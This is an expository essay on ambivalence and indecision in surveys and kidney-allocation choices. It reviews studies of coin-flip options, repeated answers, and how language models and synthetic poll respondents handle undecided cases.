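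None of these interviews concerned abortion, on which people's answers may be more stable. Zaller and Feldman expect more stable answers on issues that people often think about, and cite earlier research suggesting that this holds for moral issues. They also describe experiments by Tourangeau and colleagues (1989) on people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it important. Earlier questions in the survey moved these people's answers by 36 percentage points on defence spending but only 4 on abortion. Perhaps people with mixed feelings about abortion have already heard most of what a questionnaire could remind them of.

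### Separating ambivalence from lack of information

Anna's answers vary because she has strong reasons on both sides. Beth's may vary because she knows little about abortion policy and has to guess. More information should help Beth settle on an answer, but it is less likely to help Anna, who already knows the arguments. R. Michael Alvarez and John Brehm used this difference in *American Ambivalence Towards Abortion Policy* (1995) to distinguish ambivalence from uncertainty statistically.

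Their starting point is the probit model, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no answers. Each person has an average position m, above zero if she leans towards legal abortion and below zero if she leans against. On the day of the survey a random amount is added to m, and she says "yes" if the total is above zero. If s is the typical size of that random amount, then

P(yes) = Φ(m/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The ordinary model gives everyone the same s. Alvarez and Brehm let s differ between people, depending on such things as how well informed they are and whether their values conflict. With m = 1, a person with s = 1 says "yes" 84% of the time. If s is 2, she does so 69% of the time, and if s is 0.5, about 98% of the time.

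If people are unsure because they lack information, better informed people should have a smaller s. If they are ambivalent, s should be larger for people whose values conflict, and information should not reduce it. Alvarez and Brehm's later paper, *Are Americans Ambivalent Towards Racial Policies?* (1997), says that ambivalence comes from "incommensurable" choices. This makes their concept closer to incomparability than to the psychologists' concept of mixed feelings about one thing.

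On abortion, Alvarez and Brehm concluded that many Americans really are ambivalent, because they value both a woman's right to choose and the life of the fetus. *Polarization and Compromise* (1995) supports the link with values using a different method. In its survey of 437 people, those whose core values conflicted over abortion held their attitudes less strongly on most measures of attitude strength. When Alvarez and Brehm applied their own method to four racial policies, they got the opposite result and attributed the variability to uncertainty instead of ambivalence. The method therefore doesn't find ambivalence on every issue, which is somewhat reassuring.

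A serious weakness of the method is that the answers depend only on the ratio m/s. A 69% chance of "yes" could come from a person with m = 1 and s = 2, or from one with m = 0.5 and s = 1, even though the first has a stronger average position and wavers more around it. The researcher can separate the two only by assuming that the equation for m is correct. If well-informed people hold more extreme positions than the equation allows for, their answers will be more predictable than expected, and the model will estimate a smaller s. Information will then appear to have reduced uncertainty when it has not. Mistakes about s also distort the estimates of what determines m.

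When each person answers only once, there is no record of anyone wavering, so the model infers s from how much people with similar characteristics differ from one another. It therefore can't tell disagreement between people from indecision within each person, just as a single poll can't tell the divided town from the torn town.

The published estimates also proved hard to reproduce. Researchers who later tried to replicate the abortion study and one other traced their difficulties to inaccurate statistical software, errors in the published formulas and results, coding mistakes, and incomplete records of the data and estimation settings. Because of these problems, the variance estimates deserve less confidence than a direct measure of mixed feelings, such as Kaplan's two questions, though Americans may still be ambivalent about abortion.

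### Data that a single answer doesn't supply

Suppose that a dataset records only that Anna said "for". To find out whether she was ambivalent, a researcher would need at least one of the following:

- Separate positive and negative ratings of legal abortion, for a computed index.
- Her own report of how torn she feels, preferably after she has thought about both sides.
- Her answers to the same question on several occasions, with her reasons each time.

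A variance model needs a large sample with measures of each person's information and values, and it describes people with Anna's profile rather than Anna herself. Repeated interviews cost the most of these methods with human respondents and the least with simulated ones, but a language model's answers can vary for reasons unrelated to mixed feelings.

Asking for separate ratings adds only one question, but the survey has to include it from the start. An analyst can subtract one rating from the other to get roughly what a single scale would have shown, but can't recover the two ratings from a single-scale answer. Anna, at (4, 4), and Beth, at (1, 1), both answer 4 on the single scale.

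## Choosing a kidney recipient when a coin flip is allowed

A hospital with one kidney and two suitable patients can't answer "don't know" as someone taking a survey can, because it has to give the kidney to one of them. A coin flip lets people express indecision while still selecting a recipient. McElfresh and colleagues offered this option to people recruited online in the US, who chose between pairs of imaginary patients described by age, number of dependent children and alcohol consumption. The researchers told participants that a patient who didn't get the kidney would probably die within a year.

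### Discarding coin flips or splitting them

In the first of two studies, 62 people answered 15 questions with the coin available, and 60 answered the same questions without it. On each question, both groups gave more votes to the same patient. The group with the coin cast 581 votes for these more popular patients and 74 for the others, and chose the coin 275 times. The group without it cast 751 votes for the more popular patients and 149 for the others.

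Analysts usually either discard ties, which assumes that the people who flipped would otherwise have voted like everyone else, or give half a vote to each patient, which assumes that those people had no leaning. If either assumption were right, the coin group's figure, adjusted that way, would match the forced-choice figure.

| Share of votes for the majority patient | Coin flips discarded | Coin flips split in half | Forced choice |
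|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 questions | 88.7% | 77.3% | 83.4% |
| Question 1 | 86.1% | 71.0% | 63.3% |
| Question 10 | 81.5% | 63.7% | 90.0% |

Over all 15 questions, discarding the coin flips overshoots the forced-choice figure by about five points, and splitting them undershoots it by about six. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both assumptions (p < 0.01 for each). Their test treats all the votes as independent, but each person cast 15 of them, so the p-values somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence.

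If the two groups were otherwise alike, the table also shows what the coin flippers would have done under forced choice. At the forced-choice rate of 83.4%, the coin group's 930 answers would have included 776 votes for the majority patient. The group gave 581 such votes, so the other 195 would have come from the 275 coin flips, or about 71% of them. The flippers therefore leaned toward the majority patient, but less strongly than the people who chose a patient.

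That average covers very different questions. On question 1, 26 people flipped the coin (the paper's appendix prints 2, but the totals require 26), and the forced-choice result is closer to what splitting predicts. On question 10, 35 of 62 people flipped, yet 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient. Splitting predicts a very different result from that, while discarding predicts one close enough for chance to explain the gap. With about 60 people per group, figures for single questions are rough, but neither way of counting coin flips seems to suit both questions.

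McElfresh and colleagues describe a case with the same pattern as question 10. Two patients are identical except that one has 3 drinks a week and the other has 4. Participants overwhelmingly picked the patient with 3 when they had to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. The researchers suggest that forced-choice data may therefore be biased against people who drink a little more. The effect on a fitted model can be large. On question 10 alone, the Bradley–Terry model would put the majority patient 2.2 points ahead using the forced-choice votes, but only 0.6 points ahead using the coin group's votes with the flips divided equally between the two patients.

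The drinks example is also a problem for the small-improvement test, because the patient with 3 drinks is already a slightly improved version of the other one. A person who flips a coin between them may have reasons other than incomparability. If she counts drinking against a patient, she can rank the two, but she may think that one drink shouldn't decide who lives. Or she may consider one drink irrelevant, and use it when forced to choose only because she has nothing else to go on.

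### Five formulas for indecision

McElfresh and colleagues then tried to model why people flip. In their models, a person has a utility u for each patient and gives a score S to each of the three possible answers: patient A, patient B or the coin. The probability of an answer r is

P(r) = exp(S_r) / (exp(S_A) + exp(S_B) + exp(S_coin))

With only two answers, this would be the Bradley–Terry formula. The five models differ in how they compute the scores. Each has a threshold, λ, that varies from person to person.

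| Model | The person tends to flip when | Score for A | Score for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | the patients are nearly equal | u(A) − u(B) | λ |
| Large difference | the patients are far apart | u(A) − u(B) | 2\|u(A) − u(B)\| − λ |
| Both bad | neither patient is good enough | u(A) | λ |
| Both good | both patients are good enough | u(A) | 2 min{u(A), u(B)} − λ |
| Dominance | neither patient is better on every feature | smallest value of u_n(A) − u_n(B) over all features n | λ |

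Here u_n is the utility of a single feature, such as age. The score for B is the same as the score for A with the patients swapped. The small-difference model is close to the usual statistical treatment of ties. The researchers included the large-difference model for completeness and admit it seems counterintuitive.

Suppose a participant subtracts 0.05 points for each year of a patient's age and 0.3 for each drink, adds 1 for each child, and has a threshold of 0.5. Patient A is 30 and has 4 drinks and two children. Patient B is 50 and has 2 drinks and one child. Compared with B, A gains 1 point for age, loses 0.6 for drinking and gains 1 for children, so A is 1.4 points ahead.

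- In the small-difference model, the scores are 1.4 for A, −1.4 for B and 0.5 for the coin. The participant chooses A 68% of the time, B 4% of the time and the coin 28% of the time.
- In the dominance model, only each patient's worst comparison counts. That is −0.6 for A, because of the drinking, and −1 for B. The coin still scores 0.5, so the participant chooses A 21% of the time, B 14% of the time and the coin 64% of the time.

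McElfresh and colleagues associate the small-difference model with Chang's idea of parity. That seems wrong, because Chang's example of parity is Mozart and Michelangelo, who are very different artists. The dominance model comes closer, since it predicts a coin flip when each patient is better in some respect.

The both-good formula doesn't quite match its description either. With a threshold of 1 and utilities of 10 and 4, both patients are good enough, but the coin flip scores only 2 × 4 − 1 = 7, below the better patient's 10. A proof in the paper's appendix uses different scores that do match the description.

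The researchers also needed a rule for what an indecisive person does when there is no coin. They assume that she first draws an answer using the probabilities above. If she draws a patient, she gives that answer. If she draws the coin, then with probability q she draws again until she gets a patient, and with probability 1 − q she picks one of the two at random. Drawing again ends in A with probability P(A)/(P(A) + P(B)), so

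P(A under forced choice) = P(A) + P(coin) × [q × P(A)/(P(A) + P(B)) + (1 − q)/2]

In the small-difference example, this gives 94% for A if she always draws again (q = 1) and 82% if she always picks at random (q = 0). For a single person, always drawing again is the same as discarding her coin flips, and always picking at random is the same as splitting them.

In both the preprint and the conference paper, McElfresh and colleagues' formula swaps q and 1 − q relative to the verbal description. This doesn't affect how well the models fit, since q can take any value between 0 and 1, but anyone who uses the verbal description to interpret a fitted q would get its meaning backwards.

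### Fitting the models to individuals

The second study had 132 people in each group after exclusions, and each person compared 40 pairs of randomly generated patients. In the coin group, 26 people never flipped, and the researchers dropped them because their answers can't show what makes them indecisive. For everyone else, the researchers fitted each model to 20 of the person's answers and tested it on the other 20. They also tried three alternatives: the standard logit model (the Bradley–Terry approach), random answering, and a small neural network.

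| Best-fitting model | Coin group (106 people) | Forced-choice group (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 29 | 26 |
| Large difference | 11 | 31 |
| Both bad | 8 | 1 |
| Both good | 22 | 1 |
| Dominance | 0 | 2 |
| Standard logit | 5 | 4 |
| Random answering | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 |

Each model was the best fit for less than a third of the coin group. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that no single model reflects everyone's choices, and that some people flip for reasons other than finding the two patients nearly equal. This is plausible but less certain than the counts suggest, because 20 answers are not many for choosing among eight models whose predictions are about equally good. Even if everyone followed the same model, other models would fit some people best by chance. For the median person in the coin group, the both-good model gave the actual answers a typical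 probability of 44%, compared with 43% for the small-difference model, 41% for the standard logit and 33% for random answering.

In the forced-choice group, the small-difference and large-difference models fitted equally well, although they explain coin flips in opposite ways. Forced choices therefore reveal very little about when people would have wanted to flip the coin.

Both of these models also did better than the standard logit on forced answers, which McElfresh and colleagues take as a sign that the models represent people's decisions more accurately. But both models score A by u(A) − u(B) and B by u(B) − u(A), so the gap between the scores is twice the gap in utility. Because the fitting procedure limited the weight of every feature to between −1 and 1, this doubling may have improved their results simply by letting them represent stronger preferences than the logit could. The both-bad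 and both-good models, which lack the doubling, did no better than the logit on forced answers.

The researchers also fitted models to the pooled answers of 100 people. The neural network predicted the coin group best, followed by the small-difference model. Like a single poll, however, a group model doesn't show whether people disagree with each other or are each torn.

### How often people reverse their own answers

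Asking the same person again avoids this problem. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people make kidney choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two studies analyzed choices from 52 people, who saw the same six pairs of patients twice in every session. These pairs were hidden among others, and the patients and features appeared in a different order.

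People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three pairs about which nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88% of the time on the three controversial pairs. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. Misclicks don't seem to explain the changes, because a window asked people to confirm every choice and they went back less than 2% of the time.

One controversial pair split the votes 53% to 47%. If everyone had chosen at random, a person's more common answer would have made up about 59% of their 20 answers (more than 50%, because one patient usually comes out ahead by chance). It actually made up 86%. The near-even split therefore came mostly from people disagreeing with each other, as in the divided town, rather than from individuals being torn.

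The reversals don't look like carelessness. On the same pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. Their answers were also less stable when a Bradley–Terry model of their own choices gave the two patients similar scores (a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in scores). That correlation is partly circular, because the model also used the repeated answers, and wavering on a pair pulls its two scores together.

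Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, removed the circularity by estimating each person's weights only from pairs that weren't repeated. People's choices were still less stable on pairs with similar scores. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, average reversal rates ranged from 6% to 20% depending on the pair. Reversals were rarest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

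Similar scores suggest indifference. Boerstler and colleagues point out that an indifferent person can pick a different patient each time and still follow a consistent strategy. But they also found signs that people's strategies changed. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. The predictions matched on 80% of pairs when both sessions came from the same person and on 73% when they came from different people. Some mismatch is inevitable with 60 answers per session, but the predictions matched on 89% of pairs for simulated participants who followed one fixed rule.

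Keswani and colleagues found that this agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, and that some people came to rely on fewer features. They argue that an AI system should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from fatigue. A list of choices doesn't show why a person's choices changed, so somebody has to ask. In the interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), several participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while they were explaining their reasons. Four others said they needed more information, which could change their judgment.

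### Changing answers on purpose

People can also reverse their choices deliberately, though Boerstler, Keswani and their colleagues treat reversals mainly as involuntary. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had 80 students choose between pairs of lotteries with small cash prizes. When the researchers repeated the same questions three times at long intervals, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question. When they then asked questions three times in a row and announced the repetition beforehand, 71% gave varying answers, even though nobody could have forgotten the previous answer and there was hardly time for a change of mood.

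The experimenters paid for only one randomly chosen round, so a student who answered "safe, safe, risky" was in effect giving herself a one-in-three chance of the risky lottery. Among students who varied their answers when a question was repeated in a row, 79% wrote afterwards that they had done it deliberately, usually to hedge, and only one mentioned indifference. In one part of the experiment, students could pay about five cents to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did so at least once. Someone who is exactly indifferent has no reason to pay, because she could take either lottery without the coin.

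Students varied their answers almost only on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. In a separate experiment, 57 students chose whether they and two others would receive $13 each or $17, $27 and $1. Asked three times in a row, 42% varied their answers, so the behaviour isn't limited to gambling with one's own money.

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, dispute that most inconsistency is deliberate. They note that the lottery pairs in the earlier experiment were either very close in value or very far apart, which made it difficult to separate the effect of closeness from that of a "hard" question. In their own experiments, which included many intermediate pairs, people were less consistent the closer a pair was to indifference, and they chose a coin flip more often on close pairs. When the coin cost money, people chose it only 4.5% of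 the time, and 165 of 221 participants never did.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also compared how often people chose each lottery when asked repeatedly with the mixture they chose when they could randomise openly, and found that the two did not match. An indecision option and a repeated question therefore measure different things, even if how close the options are affects both, so a researcher can't simply substitute one for the other.

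The dispute continues in *Beyond Noise*, where Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) replicated the persistent variation and linked it to conflict between prominent attributes of the lotteries, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes. They found that task difficulty could not explain it. Their explanation resembles the dominance model, which was not the best fit for anyone in the kidney experiment's coin group. Conflict may matter more in choices between lotteries than between patients, or the dominance formula may be too crude to detect it, because a single bad comparison sets a patient's whole score.

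### Fairness, responsibility and the coin

Researchers have since let language models choose a coin flip too, so it matters why a person chooses one. She may know which patient she would pick, but think that both deserve an equal chance or that the decision shouldn't be hers. In that case, her choice reflects her view of how the decision should be made, and researchers can't tell from it whether her preference is settled.

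Some evidence supports this objection. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reviews an experiment by Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher in which people could take €7.50 for themselves, take €5 each for themselves and another person, or flip a coin. About a third flipped the coin, compared with only 6% when the choice was between money and a mug for themselves. Fairness may explain the difference, but people may also have been torn between selfishness and generosity.

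Wording also matters. In one experiment covered by the review, 53% of people let a free coin flip decide. In another, people picked "I am not sure what to choose" less than 10% of the time, although it also led to a random draw. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that many people who are happy to use a coin wouldn't describe themselves as unsure.

Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker report the 53% in *Flipping a Coin* and attribute such choices to an aversion to responsibility. They found a similar pattern among applicants to German universities, who had to submit several rankings of universities at once, only one of which would count. According to Agranov and Ortoleva's review, 14% submitted rankings that contradicted each other without any strategic reason. These applicants were choosing for themselves, so fairness to somebody else can't explain the contradictions,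 though hedging could.

However, the objection does not explain every coin flip. Someone who believed that all patients deserve an equal chance, or that nobody should play god, would flip on all 15 of the kidney questions. But the number of people who flipped ranged from 7 to 35 out of 62 depending on the question, so the details of the patients mattered. The lottery experiments provide similar evidence, though no other person's claim was at stake in them. People chose the coin more often when Alós-Ferrer and colleagues halved all the prizes, which brought the options closer together.

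A more moderate version of the objection is that people may consider a coin flip fair unless one patient has a sufficiently stronger claim. They would then flip when the difference between the patients falls below some threshold, as the small-difference model predicts. But someone who can't tell which patient has the stronger claim would behave the same way. A good fit for the model therefore can't show whether a person is undecided or ranks the patients but considers the difference too small to act on.

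The first kidney study allows a rough estimate of how many coin flips concealed a ranking. The estimate assumes that these rankings favoured the majority patient as often as the open votes did (88.7%), and that everyone else who flipped would have picked at random under forced choice. On those assumptions, about 54% of the flips must have concealed a ranking to produce the 71% calculated earlier. The true share could well be lower, because people without a settled view don't necessarily answer at random, as the question about the courts showed. Still, it would be a mistake to count all 275 flips as indecision.

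It would also be a mistake to ignore a participant's choice to flip a coin just because she ranks one patient above the other. She may slightly favour the patient with 3 drinks but still want a coin to decide. A system that learns only her ranking would give that patient the kidney every time.

McElfresh and colleagues suggest that future work ask people why they are indecisive. A study could replace the coin option with separate answers such as "both should have an equal chance", "I can't decide" and "someone else should decide", then show the same people the same pairs again without those answers. People who had said they couldn't decide would probably reverse themselves more often than people who had wanted an equal chance. The study should also question people who never use the coin, like the 26 dropped from the second study, because someone can be torn between two patients and still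 think it wrong to decide by coin flip.

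## Language models given the same kidney choices

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares nine language models' answers with people's on 14 of the patient pairs that McElfresh and colleagues devised. The paper first appeared in 2025, and its models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2024 and 2025.

In nine of the pairs, the patients differ in only one respect (age, drinking or number of dependents), and in the other five they differ in more than one. Each model went through all 14 pairs in the order people had seen them, with its earlier answers still available to it, and did this 60 times. The researchers left the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, at its default of 1. At 0 a model almost always gives its most likely answer, while at 1 it draws answers according to the probabilities it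 has computed.

### Sixty answers from one model, one answer from each person

When people had to pick a patient, 17.31% of their answers went against the majority choice for the pair. For the eight models in the paper's table, the figure ranged from 0.24% (Llama 3.3 70B, two answers out of 840) to 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku).

The answer counts in the appendix show that "majority" here means the answer a model itself gave most often, so a low figure indicates consistency, not agreement with people. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, usually picked the patient with fewer dependents when nothing else differed, whereas most people picked the one with more. The models' answers varied little, and mostly on a few pairs. DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer every time on most pairs but split 35% to 65% between a 32-year-old with two dependents and an 18-year-old with none.

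Critics of such comparisons object that 60 samples from one model are not like 60 people, who differ in their values. Dickerson and colleagues reply that they aren't treating the model as a population. They argue that if many users consult the same system, the relevant comparison is between the spread of its answers and the spread of people's answers.

That is a good reply for deployment, because a hospital that asked one of these models 60 times would get one view, whereas 60 people would have given several. But the 17.31% measures disagreement between people, not whether any of them was torn. To judge indecision, it is fairer to compare the models with one person who answers repeatedly. Boerstler and colleagues' participants kept to their usual answer at least 86% of the time, even on controversial pairs. By that standard, the models' consistency resembles that of a rather decided person,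 which is less alarming than the comparison with a crowd suggests.

### The unused coin

The coin avoids some of this difficulty, because each person can choose it for any pair. In McElfresh and colleagues' first study, people flipped it in about 30% of their answers. When Dickerson and colleagues added "Flip a coin" to the models' options, the models hardly ever chose it. They then replaced the coin with four other descriptions of indecision, including "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", which would have allowed a conditional answer. Indecision stayed rare under every wording.

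Changing the temperature didn't help much either. Four of the models never flipped at temperature 0 or 2. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 flipped almost every time at 2, but they also produced a lot of gibberish at that setting, and the researchers resampled until they got a clear answer. The flips probably have the same cause as the gibberish.

In the temperature check on the forced choices, one pair of patients differed only in how much they drank (one drink a day versus two). Five models always picked the lighter drinker at temperature 1 and the heavier drinker at temperatures 0 and 2. Temperature changes how much answers vary, not which answer is most likely, so swapped labels seem a better explanation for the reversal than a change of preference.

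Removing the chat history, so that the models saw each pair on its own, had a small effect. Gemini 1.5 Pro then chose to flip a coin every time on two of the pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B did so on one. McElfresh and colleagues' participants also tended to flip a coin when patients differed only slightly in drinking. So a model can flip a coin far too seldom overall and still do so in sensible cases.

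### Training models to flip

Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) four smaller open models on the decisions people made in McElfresh and colleagues' second study. For each of 132 people, they used 30 decisions for training and kept 10 for testing. Qwen-3-14B performed best.

| Share of human decisions predicted | Before training | After training | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
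| Two patients only | 58.03% | 76.67% | 76.58% |
| Two patients or a coin | 45.23% | 65.83% | 66.56% |

None of the models flipped a coin before training, but afterwards they did so fairly often. More than 60% of their flips were on decisions where the person had picked a patient, and they didn't flip on more than 75% of the decisions where the person had.

The rate of indecision and its placement are therefore separate things to measure. Suppose that people flip in 30 decisions out of 100. A model that flips in 30 decisions chosen at random has the right rate, but on average only 9 of its flips coincide with a human flip. It misplaces 70% of its own flips and misses 70% of the human ones. Another model might flip in only 6 decisions, all among the 30 where people flip. Its rate is much too low, but it misplaces none of its flips.

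By this measure, the tuned models were only somewhat better than chance at choosing when to flip. People probably flipped in 20 to 30% of the test cases. Qwen's untrained accuracy was 58% without the coin and 45% with it, roughly what you would expect if people flipped 22% of the time and the model got all of those cases wrong. Random flips would then have been right 20 to 30% of the time, while the tuned models' flips were right less than 40% of the time. The tuned models probably also flipped at a different rate than people. If they came close to both limits, with 40% of their flips correct and 25% of human flips matched, they flipped about five-eighths as often as people.

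The rise in accuracy is very weak evidence of how Qwen handles indecision. Catching a quarter of the human flips would contribute at most 7 or 8 points to its 65.83%, so most of the improvement must have come from choosing between patients. A small neural network trained only on the kidney decisions did just as well, which suggests that Qwen's prior information about people was not much use here.

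Some of the misplacement was unavoidable, though, because the training prompts described the two patients but not the person deciding. Of the 132 people, 26 never flipped, and even a model with the exact share of people who would flip on each pair couldn't have identified which decisions were theirs. A model can predict flips on the wrong pairs or for the wrong people, and the published percentages don't separate these two errors.

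In another experiment in the paper, the researchers showed eight models 20 of a person's decisions and asked them to predict that person's other 20. When the coin was an option, no model got more than 54.47% right, and GPT-4o did slightly worse than it had without the examples. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions got 76.09% right, so the examples contained usable information. Some of that information may have been simply whether the person ever used the coin.

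Which comparisons a model is indecisive about matters because a person's indecision can reveal how she weighs things. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes an interview in which a participant had to choose between a patient who would live 10 more years and had one dependent, and one who would live 20 more years and had none. The paper argues that indecision about particular comparisons can indicate indecision between whole decision rules. Someone who hesitates here may be unsure how much a dependent should count against ten years of life. A model that is indecisive equally often, but about other pairs, would misrepresent what that person is unsure about.

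This is also a reason for caution about methods that make models less certain in all cases. *Dropouts in Confidence* (2026) reports that randomly switching off parts of a model while it answers increases its uncertainty and brings its moral choices closer to people's. But if people split 70% to 30% on a dilemma and the model is 99% sure, almost any added randomness will bring it closer to them, even if the model hasn't detected that the case is difficult.

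### Newer models and a different kidney question

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), three of the same researchers, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and got nearly the opposite result. In their scenarios, two patients have the same prospects and differ only in that Patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs. Respondents could choose Patient A, Patient B or "Decide Randomly". People chose Patient A 67.6% of the time and a random decision about 29% of the time. The models chose a random decision in 82.6% of trials.

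When the models chose to randomise, they seem to have had a settled view about how the decision should be made rather than being undecided, like the people who flip a coin because both patients deserve an equal chance. On a seven-point scale of unfairness, the models rated deciding on the basis of Patient B's habit at 5.6, while people rated it at 3.9. Hosseini and colleagues examined the written reasoning of five models. In 97% of the cases where a model held Patient B highly responsible and still chose to randomise, it acknowledged the responsibility and then appealed to fairness.

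The wording test fits this explanation only partly. Five models chose the third option in 79.3% of trials when it was "decide randomly", 73.5% when it was "flip a coin" and 77.8% when it was "leave it to chance". The share fell to 59.1% when the option was "decline to choose". A fall would be expected if the models favored equal chances, but they still declined in most trials, even though declining doesn't give anyone an equal chance.

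Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier study to the scenarios. They argue that age and dependents gave the older models an acceptable reason to prefer one patient, whereas the newer scenarios offer only blame as a reason, and the models do not use it. That is plausible, but the two studies share only one model, Llama 3.3 70B, so newer models may also be more likely to randomise in general. Testing GPT-5.5 on the original 14 pairs would help to distinguish the effect of the scenarios from that of the models.

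When the researchers asked each question separately, without the chat history, random decisions fell from 83% to 64%. In the older study, removing the history had made some models choose randomly slightly more often. Perhaps a model that can see its earlier answers tends to repeat them, whether or not it began by choosing randomly.

### Other dilemmas and other ways to abstain

Outside kidney allocation, how often models abstain depends heavily on the model and on what abstaining involves. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models moral dilemmas with "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as additional answers. Llama models still mostly chose a side, Gemma-3-4B answered "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time, and some small Mistral models were neutral on nearly every dilemma. The study had no human comparison, but a model that is neutral about everything can't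 be limiting its indecision to the dilemmas that warrant it.

The same study has some evidence that neutral answers can be informative. The researchers asked each model to compare values in the abstract, ranked its values from the answers, and checked the ranking against its forced choices in the dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the abstract questions allowed neutral answers and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking. When the model was neutral, a forced answer would apparently have been mostly noise.

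Recent models rarely abstain from a direct multiple-choice dilemma when abstaining isn't one of the listed options. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast failed to give a usable answer at most 0.4% of the time. Free-text answers are harder to score. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) collected 1,000 answers to a trolley question from GPT-4o, an older model, and 490 were neither yes nor no. Either 54 or 353 were uncommitted, depending on whether an answer that opens with an apology and then discusses the dilemma counts as a refusal.

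Handing the decision to a person is a different kind of response. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had models predict whom a person would want a self-driving car to save, then either act on the prediction or escalate to a human. The models escalated between 68% and 100% of the time, mainly in response to uncertainty in estimating the person's view.

None of these dilemmas has a correct answer that would show where a model should abstain. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by giving models a person's stated preferences and asking questions that the preferences either settled or left open. Suppose someone ranks four items a, b, c and d from best to worst. That ranking doesn't determine whether she would prefer a and d together or b and c together. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini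 2.5 Pro and an open OpenAI model nearly always favoured the bundle with the single best item, usually without mentioning that this was an assumption. They did so even when that bundle had one item and the other had 20.

The models made different mistakes on questions about single items when the person had compared only some of them. GPT-5.2 and the open model were too quick to conclude that two items were incomparable, so they did well on questions that the stated preferences left open and badly on those that a chain of preferences would have settled. Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer helped Gemini recognise open questions, but it also led Claude to choose that answer when the preferences settled the question.

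## Synthetic poll respondents who rarely say "don't know"

Most of the kidney experiments asked a model for its own choice. In a synthetic poll, the model answers as a particular person, so it should be undecided where that person would be. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested such polls for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, using digital twins, simulated respondents that each answer from a profile of a person. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. According to a chapter of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

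If nearly all synthetic respondents give the same answer, indecision may have disappeared, but so may disagreement. Suppose that 80 people in 100 support a policy, 12 oppose it and 8 aren't sure, while 99 of their 100 synthetic twins support it. At least 11 of the 19 additional supporters must be twins of opponents. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* likewise warns that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement. Finding out what happens to undecided people requires counting the "don't know" answers separately.

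### Verasight's tests

Verasight, a US polling company, made that comparison in June 2025. It surveyed 1,500 American adults, then gave several language models each person's demographic and political characteristics and had the models answer the same questions, with "don't know" among the options. On a question about approval of the president, about 3% of people chose "don't know", while the models almost never did. The models also gave essentially no "don't know" answers to a question about zoning, the rules on what people may build where. The zoning result seems more worrying, because most people have heard far less about zoning than about the president.

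Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with synthetic ones. Pew also has a stake, since Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, commits it to surveying only real people. Companies that sell synthetic respondents have the opposite interest. Counting "don't know" answers requires little interpretation, but whoever runs the test still chooses the questions and writes the prompts. For a later comparison with 2,000 adults, Morris and Leff, in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, reduced their own influence over the choice of questions by inviting other pollsters and market researchers to submit questions. The synthetic sample again failed to reproduce people's response patterns, on both political and non-political questions.

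The prompts may matter even more than the questions. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) kept the question wording and the facts about each respondent the same and changed only the order of the facts, which could move the overall result by ten points or more. A synthetic poll with 6% "don't know" answers under one prompt might therefore have a very different share under another. Near-zero rates from several models are harder to attribute to an unlucky ordering, though repeating the test with the facts shuffled would be an easy way to check.

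### Why accuracy scores can miss the problem

A model that never answers "don't know" loses little accuracy when few people give that answer. Suppose that 40% of people approve of the president, 57% disapprove and 3% don't know, and that a model reports 41.5%, 58.5% and 0%. Its errors are 1.5, 1.5 and 3 points, an average of 2. If 38.5% had said "don't know", as they did about the estate tax in Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, and the model had split them equally between the two sides, the average error would be almost 26 points.

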